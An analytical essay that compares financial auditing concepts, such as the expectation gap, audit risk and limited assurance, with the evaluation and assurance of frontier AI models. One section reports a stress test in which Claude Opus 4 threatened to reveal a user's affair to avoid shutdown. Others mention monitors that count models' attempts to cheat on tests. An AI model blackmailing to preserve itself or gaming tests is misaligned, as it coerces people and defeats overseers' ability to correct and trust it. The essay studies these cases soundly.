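# The Audit Expectation Gap and Audit as Ritual in AI Assurance

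## What an audit is and what it promises

An audit is an independent examination of a claim or system against stated criteria, ending in a conclusion that outsiders rely on. In the most familiar kind, the financial audit, an outside accounting firm examines a company's yearly accounts and issues an opinion that investors, lenders and regulators read. Organizations also commission audits of their energy use, information security and, more recently, artificial intelligence. All of these audits aim to produce assurance, which is justified confidence for people who cannot check for themselves.

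Accounting scholars have long disputed whether audits deliver what they promise. They use the term "audit expectation gap" for the difference between what society expects of auditors and what it perceives them to deliver. The British accounting professor Michael Power argued that auditing can spread because it gives comfort and legitimacy, whether or not it detects much. Both ideas apply to AI, where tests, published reports and outside reviews now serve as grounds for trusting the companies that build the most capable systems. Comparing these checks with a financial audit requires some terms that accountants have defined in detail.

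### Three parties and a chain of steps

The IAASB, the international board that writes auditing standards, requires at least three separate parties for any audit. One party answers for the thing under examination and usually makes a claim about it. An auditor examines the claim. A third party, which the board calls the intended users, relies on the result. In a financial audit these are the company's management, the audit firm and the investors. Management may read the report too, but it cannot be the only reader, because work that serves only the client is consulting.

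*Three party relationship*, a guide from ICAEW, the English chartered accountants' institute, explains that either the company or the users may hire the auditor. It also warns that when a company puts a report on its website, strangers may read it without understanding what it is for. An auditor should accept a job that involves publishing a report this way only if they can identify a typical user, because otherwise nobody can tell which criteria would suit the readers.

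Suppose a company reports its greenhouse gas emissions. The emissions are the subject matter, and the criteria are the protocols that define what counts as an emission and how to add emissions up. Applying the protocols produces the claim, a statement that the company emitted so many tons. The auditor gathers evidence on whether the statement is right by those protocols and then writes a conclusion. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), the Malaysian edition of the international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial results, calls this an attestation engagement because someone other than the auditor measures the emissions. It would be a direct engagement if the auditor measured them.

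The choice of criteria can change an audit's conclusion. The IAASB says criteria should be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to users. Its example is customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases within three months. Both measures are legitimate but can give opposite answers, so a reader learns very little from the audit without knowing which one the auditor applied.

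The board treats evidence from outside the company as generally more reliable than the company's own, and what the auditor observes directly as better than what the auditor hears about. A large quantity of evidence may not make up for its poor quality. Under *International Standard on Auditing 200*, the basic rulebook for financial audits from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), management must agree before an audit can start to hand over all relevant information and give the auditor unrestricted access to staff.

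### Materiality and the two levels of assurance

Auditors look for material misstatements, not every error. A misstatement is material if one could reasonably expect it to influence the decisions that users make on the basis of the accounts. A retailer that values $20 million of unsellable stock at full price has made a material misstatement. Forgetting a $300 stationery bill also misstates the retailer's profit, but no lender will care, and the auditor has no duty to find it.

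A financial audit promises reasonable assurance that the accounts are free of material misstatement. IFAC defines reasonable assurance as a "high, but not absolute" level. It is not absolute because auditors test samples, many figures in the accounts are estimates, and managers may withhold or forge documents, while auditors have no legal power of search. Audits are also limited because users want the opinion within a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost. People outside the profession may be surprised that, according to IFAC, the later discovery of a material fraud does not by itself show that the auditor broke the rules. A clean opinion also gives no assurance about the company's future viability or the competence of its managers.

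With limited assurance, the auditor accepts a greater risk of being wrong than with reasonable assurance and does less work, checking the areas where a misstatement is likely and investigating further only if there are signs of one. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Framework for Assurance Engagements* (2022) calls a reasonable-assurance engagement on past financial information an "audit" and a limited-assurance one a "review".

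Auditors word their conclusions differently at the two levels of assurance. After a reasonable-assurance engagement, the auditor writes something like "In our opinion, the financial statements present fairly, in all material respects", followed by the company's financial position and the accounting rules it applied. After a limited-assurance engagement, the auditor writes that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the statements are materially misstated. A reader of this negative wording learns only that the auditor noticed no problem, not whether the auditor thinks the accounts are fair, so the value of the conclusion depends on how thoroughly the auditor looked.

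The IAASB requires limited assurance to add clearly more than an inconsequential amount to users' confidence, and lets it range from just above that floor to just below reasonable assurance, so identically worded conclusions can rest on very different amounts of work. But materiality and the standard for criteria are the same at both levels. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence for reasonable assurance may not switch to limited assurance for that reason. An auditor also may not issue a clean conclusion at either level if the company has blocked evidence the auditor needed.

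### The audit risk model

How hard should the auditor look? The profession has a formula for thinking about it:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that the auditor signs off on financial statements that contain a material misstatement. *AS 1101* (2010), a standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, divides it into three parts. Inherent risk is how prone an item is to material misstatement before anyone applies controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's own controls fail to prevent or catch the misstatement in time. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's procedures then miss it. The auditor can only assess inherent and control risk, which belong to the company, but can lower detection risk by testing more or testing better.

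Say the auditor will tolerate an audit risk of 5%. The item is as risky as can be, so inherent risk is 1. The company's controls catch about half of material misstatements, so control risk is 0.5. Then

detection risk = 0.05 ÷ (1 × 0.5) = 0.10

and the auditor's tests may miss at most one in ten of the misstatements that reach them. Out of 1,000 accounts that each start with a material misstatement, the controls catch 500, the auditor must catch 450 of the remaining 500, and 50 get through. With worthless controls the permitted detection risk falls to 5%. With controls that catch nine in ten it rises to 50%, and the auditor can do far less.

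Audit risk therefore depends heavily on the auditor's view of the controls. An auditor who assumes a control risk of 0.5 when the controls in fact catch nothing, and who tests to a detection risk of 10%, ends up with an audit risk of 10%, double the target. This is why auditors test controls before relying on them. In an example from PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the standard on sampling, an auditor who will tolerate a failure rate of 5% checks 60 items. The auditor may accept the control if there are no failures, but two would be too many. If the true failure rate were 5%, the auditor would find no failures in 60 items only about 4.6% of the time (0.95 to the power 60).

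The formula is less exact than it looks. The PCAOB offers it as a planning aid that leaves factors out, and IFAC regards risk assessment as a matter of judgment rather than precise measurement. For the multiplication to work, detection risk has to mean the chance of missing the particular misstatements that got past the controls, and these may be the hardest to find. IFAC names collusion and management override as ways around controls, and a manager who can override a control may also be able to forge the document that the auditor inspects. Control risk and detection risk therefore rise together when someone is trying to deceive.

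### The AI counterparts

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can find security holes in software or whether it cheats on tasks. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use the word for any activity that measures or analyzes the properties of AI systems or of the organizations running them. They reserve "audit" for a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organization's records, technology and claims to assure others that the claims are accurate or that standards are being met. Several of them work for organizations that assess AI models and so have a stake in the growth of such work, but the distinction is sound and accountants would recognize it. A count of the boxes in a warehouse is not an audit of the accounts, but it becomes evidence in one when an independent person uses it to judge a claim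 and reports the judgment to people outside the organization.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" for a retrospective and somewhat punitive look at a system's outcomes, and "assurance" for a constructive process that covers the system's whole life, including how people built it. The IAASB instead treats an audit as one kind of assurance engagement. A reader who sees "AI assurance" in a company's brochure can't tell which sense the company means.

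As of late 2026, four practices besides the plain evaluation serve some of the functions of an audit. In a system card, a developer describes a model's behavior and risks. In a risk report, the developer goes further and argues how dangerous its models are, and outsiders sometimes review the argument. Government bodies, mainly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some models before release. Private organizations also carry out third-party reviews, which range from testing a public product to reading confidential material under contract.

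The comparison below is an inference. It applies the IAASB's elements of an assurance engagement to these practices, using what Brundage and colleagues report about outside access.

| Practice | Independent examiner | Agreed criteria | Access to inside evidence | Conclusion for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial audit | Yes | Yes, the accounting rules | Yes, as a condition of the job | Yes, in standard wording |
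| Developer's own evaluation | No | The developer picks the test | Full | A score, if the developer publishes it |
| System card | No, though it may cite outside tests | None in common | Full | The developer's own description |
| Risk report | Only if outsiders review it | Mostly the developer's own | Full for the developer, partial for reviewers | The developer's own argument |
| Government testing | Yes | The tester's own | As far as the developer grants it | Findings about a model, seldom an opinion on the developer's claims |
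| Third-party review | Usually | Rarely any in common | By individual contract, or none | Sometimes |

System cards and risk reports play the same role as a company's accounts. They are the developer's claims, and publishing them in great detail does not make them audited. Government testing is closer to a direct engagement, in which the tester measures the model firsthand. Brundage and colleagues credit British and American government testers with finding safety problems that developers fixed before release. This helps developers and the public, but it is different from telling outsiders whether a developer's safety claims are true.

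Third-party review comes closest to an audit, but it is weak on access and criteria. Most outside assessments rely on public information, according to Brundage and colleagues. When developers do grant access, they use one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The paper places the best current practice at the lowest of four proposed AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit of a developer supports. A conclusion about an AI system can also become misleading within days or weeks as the developer alters the system, whereas a financial auditor gives an opinion on a past year, which will not change.

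The lack of criteria seems to be the more basic problem. The IAASB holds that without suitable criteria, any conclusion is open to individual interpretation, and Brundage and colleagues concede that auditing needs a meaningful set of safety standards to audit against. Aerospace has such standards. According to *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026), certification there requires independent outside auditors, a traceable process tied to a standard, and tests at the same level as the fault, so that a whole-system fault requires a whole-system test. Much of what is called AI audit does not meet these conditions.

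Hiring software is a partial exception. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires independent bias audits of automated tools used in hiring and promotion, which gives an auditor something definite to check. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024), written at BABL AI, a firm that performs these audits, sets out criteria for them modeled on financial auditing. The company runs the tests and the auditor checks the quality of the work, because, they argue, auditors who run the tests themselves cannot judge their own work impartially. Brundage and colleagues want auditors free to set their own metrics instead of validating the ones a company has picked. Lam and colleagues have a point about self-review, but their scheme puts a lot of trust in the company's choice of tests, and that looks like the larger risk with a frontier developer,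 whose claims few outsiders can reproduce.

Lam and colleagues also write that the public function of their audit, like that of a financial audit, is to provide comfort. Under the audit risk formula, if an auditor's procedures could not have found the problem, detection risk is 1, and audit risk equals the risk that remained after the company's own controls. The auditor's report may still reassure readers as much as one based on thorough testing. This raises the question of what would make a check on an AI developer a safeguard rather than a ritual.

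## What the public expects of auditors and what auditors deliver

Auditors protect people only against the problems they have a duty to look for. In 1896 the English Court of Appeal ruled on how far that duty went in a case about the Kingston Cotton Mill Company. The mill's manager had overstated its stock of cotton and yarn for years, which made a struggling business look profitable and allowed it to pay dividends it could not afford. The auditors had taken the stock figures from certificates the manager signed and had not checked them. After the company failed, its liquidator tried to hold the auditors liable for the dividends and lost. Lord Justice Lopes wrote that an auditor is "a watch-dog, but not a bloodhound". The auditor had to use reasonable care and skill but could trust long-serving employees unless something aroused suspicion.

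The court did not accept that an audited figure for stock meant that someone had looked at the stock, as a shareholder might have supposed. The profession later changed its position. In 1938 the American drug company McKesson & Robbins was found to have invented around $20 million of stock and customer debts, and American accountants soon made attending stock counts a normal part of an audit. On fraud, the profession moved in the opposite direction. Lawrence Dicksee's *Auditing* (1892), a leading British textbook, listed the detection of fraud first among the aims of an audit. By 1960 American standards included a warning not to rely on an ordinary audit to uncover embezzlement.

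### How the gap got its name

The phrase "expectation gap" goes back to 1974, according to *Closing the expectation gap in audit* (2019), a report from the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA). Carl Liggio, general counsel of the accounting firm Arthur Young, used it in his article "The Accountant's Waterloo" for the difference between the performance that accountants envision and the performance that users of accounts envision.

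Also in 1974, the American accountants' institute appointed a commission on auditors' responsibilities under Manuel Cohen, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Cohen Commission reported in 1978 that the gap was real and that the users of accounts did not seem mainly responsible for it. In 1988 a commission of the Canadian accountants' institute reached a similar view, finding that the public was largely ignorant of what auditors do but that most of what it wanted was reasonable and achievable.

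In 1987 the British accountant David Tweedie listed five different things the public wanted from auditors: a burglar alarm against fraud, a radar station to warn of insolvency, a safety net of general reassurance, an independent auditor and clear communication. Auditors could address the last two by changing their own conduct. The first three call for more work, and perhaps for something no audit can supply. Liggio's definition doesn't separate these two groups. It also leaves out cases where accountants and users agree about an auditor's job but the auditor does it badly.

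### Porter's decomposition

Brenda Porter, a New Zealand accounting scholar, built a model that covers all of these cases, first in her doctoral thesis and then in a 1993 paper. She compared society's expectations with auditors' performance as society perceives it, and placed two other quantities between them. Write E for the duties that society expects of auditors, R for the duties that it can reasonably expect, D for the duties that law and professional standards already impose, and P for the duties that people think auditors perform properly. Then

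E − P = (E − R) + (R − D) + (D − P)

The first bracket on the right is the reasonableness gap, the expectations that no auditor could reasonably meet. The other two form the performance gap. R − D is the part due to deficient standards, where a duty would be reasonable but no rule requires it. D − P is the part due to deficient performance, where a rule exists but people think auditors fall short of it.

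Suppose society expects auditors to perform 60 duties. Of these, 43 are reasonable, and the rules require 18 of those. People think auditors perform 10 of the 18 properly. The gap is then 50 duties, of which 17 are unreasonable to expect, 25 are reasonable but not required by the rules, and 8 are required but, in people's view, performed poorly.

Because the model depends on R, Porter (1990) needed a test of which duties are reasonable. In *The audit expectation-performance gap and the role of external auditors in society*, a reasonable duty must be compatible with the auditor's role in society and cost-beneficial for auditors to perform. A guarantee that a company will never go bankrupt fails both conditions, since the auditor does not run the company and no fee would cover the risk. A duty to report suspected fraud by directors to a regulator could plausibly pass. Whether it then belongs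 to R − D or D − P depends on whether the country's law already imposes it.

Porter tested the model with a mail survey in New Zealand in 1989. She sent it to what sociologists call role senders, people whose expectations shape what someone in a given position should do. They included auditors, company officers, people in finance and members of the general public. For each duty on a list, she asked whether auditors already had it, whether they should have it and how well they carried it out. The answers let her place a duty in one part of the gap and estimate how much it added to the whole gap.

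Porter (1993) attributed 34% of the gap to unreasonable expectations, 50% to deficient standards and 16% to deficient performance, as reported in Pierce and Kilcommins's *The Impact of Undergraduate Auditing Modules on the Audit Expectations Gap* (1997). By her count, about two thirds of the gap concerned things auditors could reasonably have done.

She proposed a separate remedy for each part. Education and better communication would deal with unreasonable expectations, wider standards would cover reasonable duties that no rule yet required, and stricter enforcement would correct poor work. In 1988 American standard setters issued nine standards meant to narrow the gap, including one on auditors' responsibility for detecting errors and fraud. Specht and Sandlin's *Auditor Perceptions Of SAS 99* describes a 1992 study of auditors' views on two of the nine, which found a second expectation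 gap, between the people who wrote the standards and the accountants who had to apply them. A new rule doesn't help the public if practitioners don't accept it or can't apply it, because the duty only moves from the deficient-standards part of the gap to the deficient-performance part.

Porter and others repeated the survey. *Audit expectation - performance gap in the UK in 1999*, published by the Scottish chartered accountants' institute (ICAS), compares Britain in 1999 with New Zealand in 1989 and 1999. *Audit expectation-performance gap revisited* (Porter, Ó hÓgartaigh and Baskerville, 2012) extends the results for both countries to 2008.

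Percentages from different rounds of such a survey are easy to misread. Suppose the 1989 gap totals 100 units, and stricter enforcement then halves deficient performance from 16 units to 8 while nothing else changes. The gap shrinks to 92 units, and the share of unreasonable expectations rises from 34% to 37%. That rise could be mistaken for the public becoming less reasonable, although its expectations have not changed. A fair comparison over time needs the size of each part as well as its share.

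### A survey of 11,000 people

Thirty years after Porter's first survey, ACCA surveyed 1,000 members of the public in each of eleven countries, including Britain, Greece, Malaysia and South Africa. It divided the expectation gap differently from Porter, into three parts. The knowledge gap consists of the public's mistaken beliefs about an auditor's present work. The performance gap is how far auditors fall short of what rules and standards require. The evolution gap is the difference between those requirements and what the public wants.

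Pierce and Kilcommins identified a very similar "user misunderstanding gap" in 1997, although ACCA believes the knowledge gap is its own addition to the literature. ACCA's scheme lacks Porter's test of reasonableness. The table sorts four complaints by inference from the two sets of definitions.

| Complaint | Porter's model | ACCA's model |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor broke an existing rule | Deficient performance | Performance gap |
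| No rule requires a check that would be worth its cost | Deficient standards | Evolution gap |
| The auditor did not guarantee that the company would survive | Reasonableness gap | Evolution gap |
| People believe, wrongly, that auditors already do something | No separate part | Knowledge gap |

ACCA called the knowledge gap "vast". When asked to choose among four descriptions of an auditor's job, 34% of respondents correctly answered that an auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts give a true and fair view and are free of material mistakes due to fraud or error. The share was 48% in Greece and 25% in Britain, where it matched what random guessing would produce.

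The question was hard, though. In every wrong answer, the auditor "verifies" something, and in one, the auditor verifies that the accounts contain no material mistakes due to fraud or error. A person who chose that answer understood materiality and fraud, and was wrong only in mistaking an opinion for a certainty.

ACCA also reports that 55% of respondents believed existing standards, if auditors followed them, would prevent companies from failing. In Malaysia 75% said so, while most people in Canada and New Zealand disagreed. But the statement ACCA prints above the results is "If auditors did their job as they should, we wouldn't have company failures." A respondent could take "as they should" to mean "as the standards require" or "as a decent auditor ought to". Someone who knows the standards well and thinks them far too weak could agree with the statement in the second sense, and ACCA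 would count that person as ignorant.

Seventy percent of respondents thought that audit should evolve to prevent company failures, and 35% expected auditors always to detect and report any fraud, however small. They were less willing to accept higher fees or longer audits. The most popular answer on fees was a small increase, chosen by 34%, and 31% would accept a small increase in the time an audit takes. In four of the eleven countries, the most popular answer was that audits should take less time.

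To assess the performance gap, ACCA used regulators' published findings from inspections of completed audits instead of public opinion. Between 2014 and 2017 inspectors found the most problems in five areas: accounting estimates, the testing of companies' internal controls, sampling, revenue, and audits of groups with several subsidiaries. All improved over the period except group audits, which got worse. Regulators choose risky audits to inspect, so their findings do not describe the average audit. But inspectors read the auditor's files, whereas Porter's D − P records only what people think of auditors' work. An audit firm that does good work but has a bad reputation would show a wide performance gap in Porter's survey and a narrow one in the inspection results.

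### Fraud, going concern and the limits of surveys

Most research on the expectation gap consists of surveys. *The audit expectation gap* (Quick, 2020) reviewed 88 articles and found that the most frequently identified gaps concern the detection of fraud. In a 1977 American study, bank loan officers, financial analysts and corporate financial managers all assigned auditors more responsibility for detecting irregularities and illegal acts than auditors assigned themselves. In a 1991 study, American judges expected auditors to search actively for fraud, which matters in practice because judges decide whether auditors pay damages.

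The evidence on going concern, the assumption that a company will stay in business for the foreseeable future, is more mixed. Quick's list of typical disagreements includes early warning of insolvency and the belief that a clean opinion means a company is financially sound. But a 1988 study he includes found that American auditors and commercial lending officers did not differ widely on the auditor's role when a company's survival is in doubt. Lenders judge solvency for a living and probably know how little they can learn about it from an audit opinion. ACCA's respondents had no such experience, and solvency and viability was their most common choice when asked where auditors should do more.

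Surveys are good at showing who expects what of auditors, and that expectations differ between groups of users. They can't show how well auditors perform, and they reveal little about what people would want if they had to bear the cost. ACCA tried to find this out by asking about fees and time, but "a small increase" doesn't commit respondents to a figure. The studies also vary in quality. Quick included papers from outside the established journals to make his overview complete, but warns that they are weaker on average, with incomplete descriptions of method or mere repetition of earlier studies.

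Surveys cannot settle what auditors ought to do. If 70% of the public want audits to prevent company failures, it remains open whether auditors could do this at an acceptable price, or whether it is the directors' job. Porter needed her two-part test of reasonableness to address such questions, and her critics dispute that such a test can be neutral.

### Ignorance or conflict of interest

Quick reports that the auditing profession has tended to blame the gap on users, who it says expect too much because they don't know what an audit is for and need to be taught. ACCA, itself a professional body, concedes that some in the profession may have used public ignorance as a reason to resist change, and rejects that argument. People who misunderstand what auditors do can still be right that auditors should do more.

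The British academics Christopher Humphrey, Peter Moizer and Stuart Turley argued in the early 1990s that the expectation gap had lasted too long for public ignorance to explain it. They called it defensive to teach the public what auditors see as their duties. In their view, a constructive response would change audits by giving auditors more responsibility for fraud and making them more independent of the companies they examine.

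Prem Sikka, Anthony Puxty, Hugh Willmott and David Cooper went further, arguing that the word "audit" has no fixed meaning for the public to learn. They later titled a paper "The Impossibility of Eliminating the Expectations Gap". Accountants, investors, regulators and courts each have an interest in what the word means, and the profession, which long wrote its own rules, has favored meanings that keep its responsibilities narrow. Others contest these meanings, especially after a scandal, so any settlement is temporary. On this view, educating the public amounts to asking it to accept the profession's side of an argument. As Pierce and Kilcommins summarize the charge, the profession wants to narrow the gap on its own terms.

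The history of fraud detection fits this account well. Detecting fraud was treated as the first purpose of an audit in 1892, as something no reader should rely on an audit for in 1960, and as partly the auditor's duty again in 1988. The profession had a large say in these changes to what counted as a reasonable expectation, while people's ability to catch embezzlers did not fall and rise to match.

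The profession's best reply starts from the fact that no negotiation could satisfy some expectations. No auditor can examine every transaction of a multinational company or promise that a company will survive a collapse in its market. Pierce and Kilcommins object that Sikka and his co-authors seem to ignore such expectations, and argue that education can reduce them.

They had evidence for part of this. In the 1994–95 academic year they gave Irish business and accounting students a questionnaire of true and false statements about the rules on auditors, at the start of the year (428 responses) and again near the end (390). Students marked their agreement on a five-point scale, and the researchers measured how far each answer fell from the best one. A student who strongly agreed with a false statement, such as that auditors prepare the company's accounts, would score 4, the maximum misunderstanding.

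Misunderstanding fell significantly on all four topics (duties, the legal and ethical framework, liability and the audit report) among students who took an auditing course or module. It did not fall in the other groups, which included third-year accounting students who had chosen a different elective, so another year at university is unlikely to explain the change.

ACCA's survey also supports this. Auditors currently look for material fraud and will sometimes miss it, and 46% of respondents who correctly described an auditor's job were content with that, compared with 18% of those who thought an auditor verifies the accuracy of the accounts. ACCA adds that ignorance can waste political effort, as when people demand a ban on auditors selling consulting services to their audit clients in countries where such a ban already exists.

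This evidence shows that classes correct mistakes about rules, but not that they would close the gap. The Irish students had chosen business degrees, one of the researchers taught them auditing, and the test came at the end of the same year, so we can't tell from the study how long the knowledge lasted or how an ordinary investor would respond. Most people will never take an auditing course, and the British competition authority, which ACCA quotes, observed that most will never read an auditor's opinion.

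The test also scored answers by their agreement with the current rules, so a lower misunderstanding score is compatible with the critics' claim that education teaches the profession's own definition. Learning more also doesn't necessarily improve students' opinion of auditors, because someone who knows what the rules require may notice more often when an auditor falls short of them.

ACCA's own figures raise a similar difficulty for the profession. Even among the best-informed respondents, who got the definition of an audit right, 46% accept the present position on fraud and 54% did not choose it. The comparison with the 18% is also only a correlation, since people who work in finance may both know more about audits and sympathize more with auditors.

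The central dispute is whether anyone can decide from outside the conflict which expectations of auditors are reasonable. Porter asked whether a duty is cost-beneficial for auditors to perform. But the costs of a new duty, in working hours and lawsuits, fall first on audit firms, while most of the benefits go to investors, employees and pensioners. A duty could therefore be well worth having for society and still cost the firms more than they gain. Sikka and his co-authors are right that the boundary between reasonable and unreasonable expectations is political, but that doesn't make all expectations equally good. Porter's division of the gap into three parts is still useful for asking who failed at what, provided that those who use it argue openly for where they place each expectation. Even on her own figures, educating the public could remove at most about a third of the gap.

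Later reviewers have mostly added categories of gap. Sir Donald Brydon, who reported on the quality of audit in Britain in December 2019, mentioned performance, knowledge, evolution, quality, misperception and methodology gaps, according to Accountancy Age's *Brydon and the audit gap*. ACCA's *Closing the expectation gap in auditing* (2021) returned to fraud and going concern after roundtables with auditors, investors and regulators. It found no clear evidence that a "suspicious mindset" would help auditors detect more fraud, a view close to the one Lord Justice Lopes took 125 years earlier. It recommended, however, bringing forensic specialists into the assessment of fraud risk.

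### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, joined the country's main share index in 2018. EY, one of the four largest accounting firms, had given Wirecard's accounts clean opinions for years. In June 2020 EY refused to sign the 2019 accounts because it could not confirm the existence of €1.9 billion that Wirecard claimed to hold in trustee accounts in the Philippines. Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later.

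The missing cash is mainly a case of deficient performance. Auditors ordinarily check a bank balance by writing to the bank. The *Financial Times* reported in June 2020 that for more than three years EY had not asked the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the money to confirm the balance, and had relied on documents from a trustee and from Wirecard. The auditors of the Kingston mill had made the same error, but by the time of the Wirecard audits the rules ranked outside evidence above a company's own. In 2023 the German audit regulator found that EY had breached its professional duties in the audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of companies of public interest, such as listed ones.

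EY's defense relied on the reasonableness gap. EY described an elaborate fraud by several parties around the world and said that even the most robust audit may not uncover a fraud of this kind. This is true in general, and auditing standards have long stated it. An investor who expected EY to detect every forged contract with an Asian business partner expected too much. The defense is weak for the cash, though, because the forgers controlled the paperwork but not the banks. When EY asked the Philippine banks in 2020, they said the documents were fake.

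Wirecard's reported profits are harder to classify. Much of the profit supposedly came from partner companies that processed payments where Wirecard had no license. KPMG, which Wirecard's supervisory board hired for a special investigation, reported in April 2020 that it could not establish whether this business had existed on the stated scale between 2016 and 2018, because it could not get the necessary records. In an ordinary audit, an auditor who lacks sufficient evidence must not issue a clean opinion, so part of this failure is again poor performance.

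The rules were also arguably too weak. The *Financial Times* had published allegations about Wirecard for years, but no forensic team examined the partner business until a special investigation. A requirement to use forensic specialists once serious allegations appear would probably pass Porter's test of reasonableness, and if so, the standards were deficient without it. German legislators concluded that their rules were deficient in other respects, and in 2021 they limited the time that a listed company may keep the same audit firm to ten years and raised the caps on auditors' liability. Earlier rotation might not have helped, since a new firm could also have accepted the trustee's papers.

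Some investors may have taken EY's signature as an endorsement of Wirecard's business model or its share price. That expectation falls in the reasonableness gap, and explaining what an audit opinion covers might have corrected it. But it had little to do with the central loss, because people who believed that the audited cash was real had understood the audit correctly.

Deficient performance was the smallest part of the gap in Porter's 1989 survey, at 16%, but it did the most harm at Wirecard. This is possible because her percentages reflect how many expectations people think auditors fail to meet, and one unmet expectation about a bank balance can do more harm than dozens of others. The model also doesn't cover failures by regulators. In 2019 BaFin, the German financial regulator, temporarily banned investors from betting against Wirecard's shares and filed a criminal complaint against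 journalists who had reported on the company.

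## What an AI evaluation can and cannot assure

Investors who believed Wirecard had the cash it reported were relying on an auditor's opinion, but people who rely on tests of an AI model usually have only scores and the developer's account of what they mean. An expectation gap can arise here too. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) applied the idea to AI audits, using recruitment software as an example. The public might expect an audit to confirm that the software always makes the right decision about an applicant, or that it has none of the biases people worry about. An audit could confirm only that certain measures of accuracy stay within preset limits and that the software meets a definition of fairness that the auditor and management chose.

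Porter divides the audit expectation gap into unreasonable expectations, deficient standards and deficient performance. These categories can also sort expectations of AI evaluations, although applying them this way is an inference from her definitions. Under this reading, a developer's performance is deficient if it falls short of its own public commitment, just as it is if it breaks a rule. The fit is loose in one respect, because Porter's auditors were independent of the companies they examined, whereas many evaluations of a model come from the company that built it.

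### What people take "tested" to mean

No published survey seems to have asked the public what it thinks "tested" or "audited" means for an AI model. The nearest evidence is polling that Brundage and colleagues cite, in which Americans favored independent expert evaluation of AI over companies' self-assessment, and even over direct government testing. This shows whom people want to do the testing, but a respondent could give that answer whether they expected the experts to guarantee safety or expected very little of them. So nobody can yet calculate for AI the shares that Porter calculated for financial audits.

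Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) reports, from the group's work with governments and developers, that policymakers and companies overestimate how many high-quality safety evaluations exist and underestimate how long it takes to build one. Apollo develops such evaluations, so it benefits if people see a shortage. The UK AI Security Institute has said that the science is "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe, but it values them as a check on companies' claims and an incentive to improve safety. The institute seems to expect some readers to treat an evaluation as a certificate of safety, like an accountant who warns readers that a clean opinion doesn't promise solvency.

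Journalists and lawmakers have also misread tests in the other direction. In May 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude Opus 4 had access to a fictional user's emails. The emails showed that the user planned to shut the model down and was having an affair, and the model threatened to expose the affair. The story made headlines and came up in Congress. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, most coverage did not stress that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had tried repeatedly. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, described closing off the model's other options one at a time. If the model proposed to email the chief executive, the researchers added a line saying the chief executive was on a plane.

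Lynch defended the demonstration as a way to educate people about the risk, and his colleague Evan Hubinger said Anthropic had been very clear that it was a stress test. They were entitled to run it, and it showed what the model could do under pressure. But many readers took it as a sign of how often the model would blackmail people in ordinary use, and it provides little evidence of that.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

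Testing can give a lower bound on an AI model's capabilities but not an upper bound, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains. If a model breaks into a test computer once, it can break into that kind of computer. The evaluator learns much less from a failure, because no principled method exists for telling whether the testers got the model's best performance out of it. Better prompts, better tools or more training might turn the failure into a success.

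Buffer overflows are a common software flaw in which a program writes more data to a stretch of memory than it can hold. On CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests from Meta, GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of these flaws. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model a better scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools. GPT-4 Turbo then exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts, so treating the first score as the model's limit would have understated its success rate by a factor of 20.

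Developers often use evaluations in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Barnett and Thiergart find that many safety cases rely on two premises. The first is that a model that doesn't show a capability in testing probably can't do harm with it. The second is that weaker precursor capabilities will appear before the dangerous ones, so that evaluators have time to react. Barnett and Thiergart think both premises are poorly supported. The second could fail because the time between a precursor and the dangerous capability may be shorter than the time between tests, or because one improvement in training could produce both at once.

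To judge whether criminals could misuse a model, evaluators only need to be better than the criminals at getting dangerous work out of it, and don't need to find the limit of its abilities. They may have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training or the ability to train it further on the dangerous task. These advantages disappear if attackers steal the model, and evaluators probably can't match a hostile state. The advantages also don't help assess the risk of a model acting on its own, because it might use abilities that no human tester found.

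This concession helps show which expectations are reasonable. An evaluator cannot promise that a model lacks a capability, but can report that a skilled team with certain tools spent a certain number of weeks looking for it and failed to find it, and can say which attackers have fewer resources. This conclusion resembles limited assurance, and its value depends on how thorough the search was. UK AISI already words some of its results this way. It uses an automated monitor to count how often models try to cheat on its tests, and tells readers to treat the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some attempts.

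### Three hundred clean trials

Many questions about AI models concern what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, and for these the evaluator needs a rate. Suppose an evaluator gives an AI agent 300 tasks, each with an opportunity to delete files that the agent has instructions to leave alone, and the agent never deletes any. Let p be the true failure rate and assume the trials are independent. The chance of 300 clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^300. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of such a run solves

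(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 0.0099. The evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Statisticians shorten the calculation to the "rule of three": after n trials without a failure, the upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ n.

An upper limit of 1% on a model's failure rate still allows about 10,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but the test can't distinguish these cases. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the evaluator would need about three million trials without a failure.

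Financial auditors use the same arithmetic when they accept a company's control after testing 60 items without finding a failure, but they draw those items from the transactions the company made that year. Before a model is released, there are no real uses to sample, so an evaluator has to write or collect tasks that might resemble future use.

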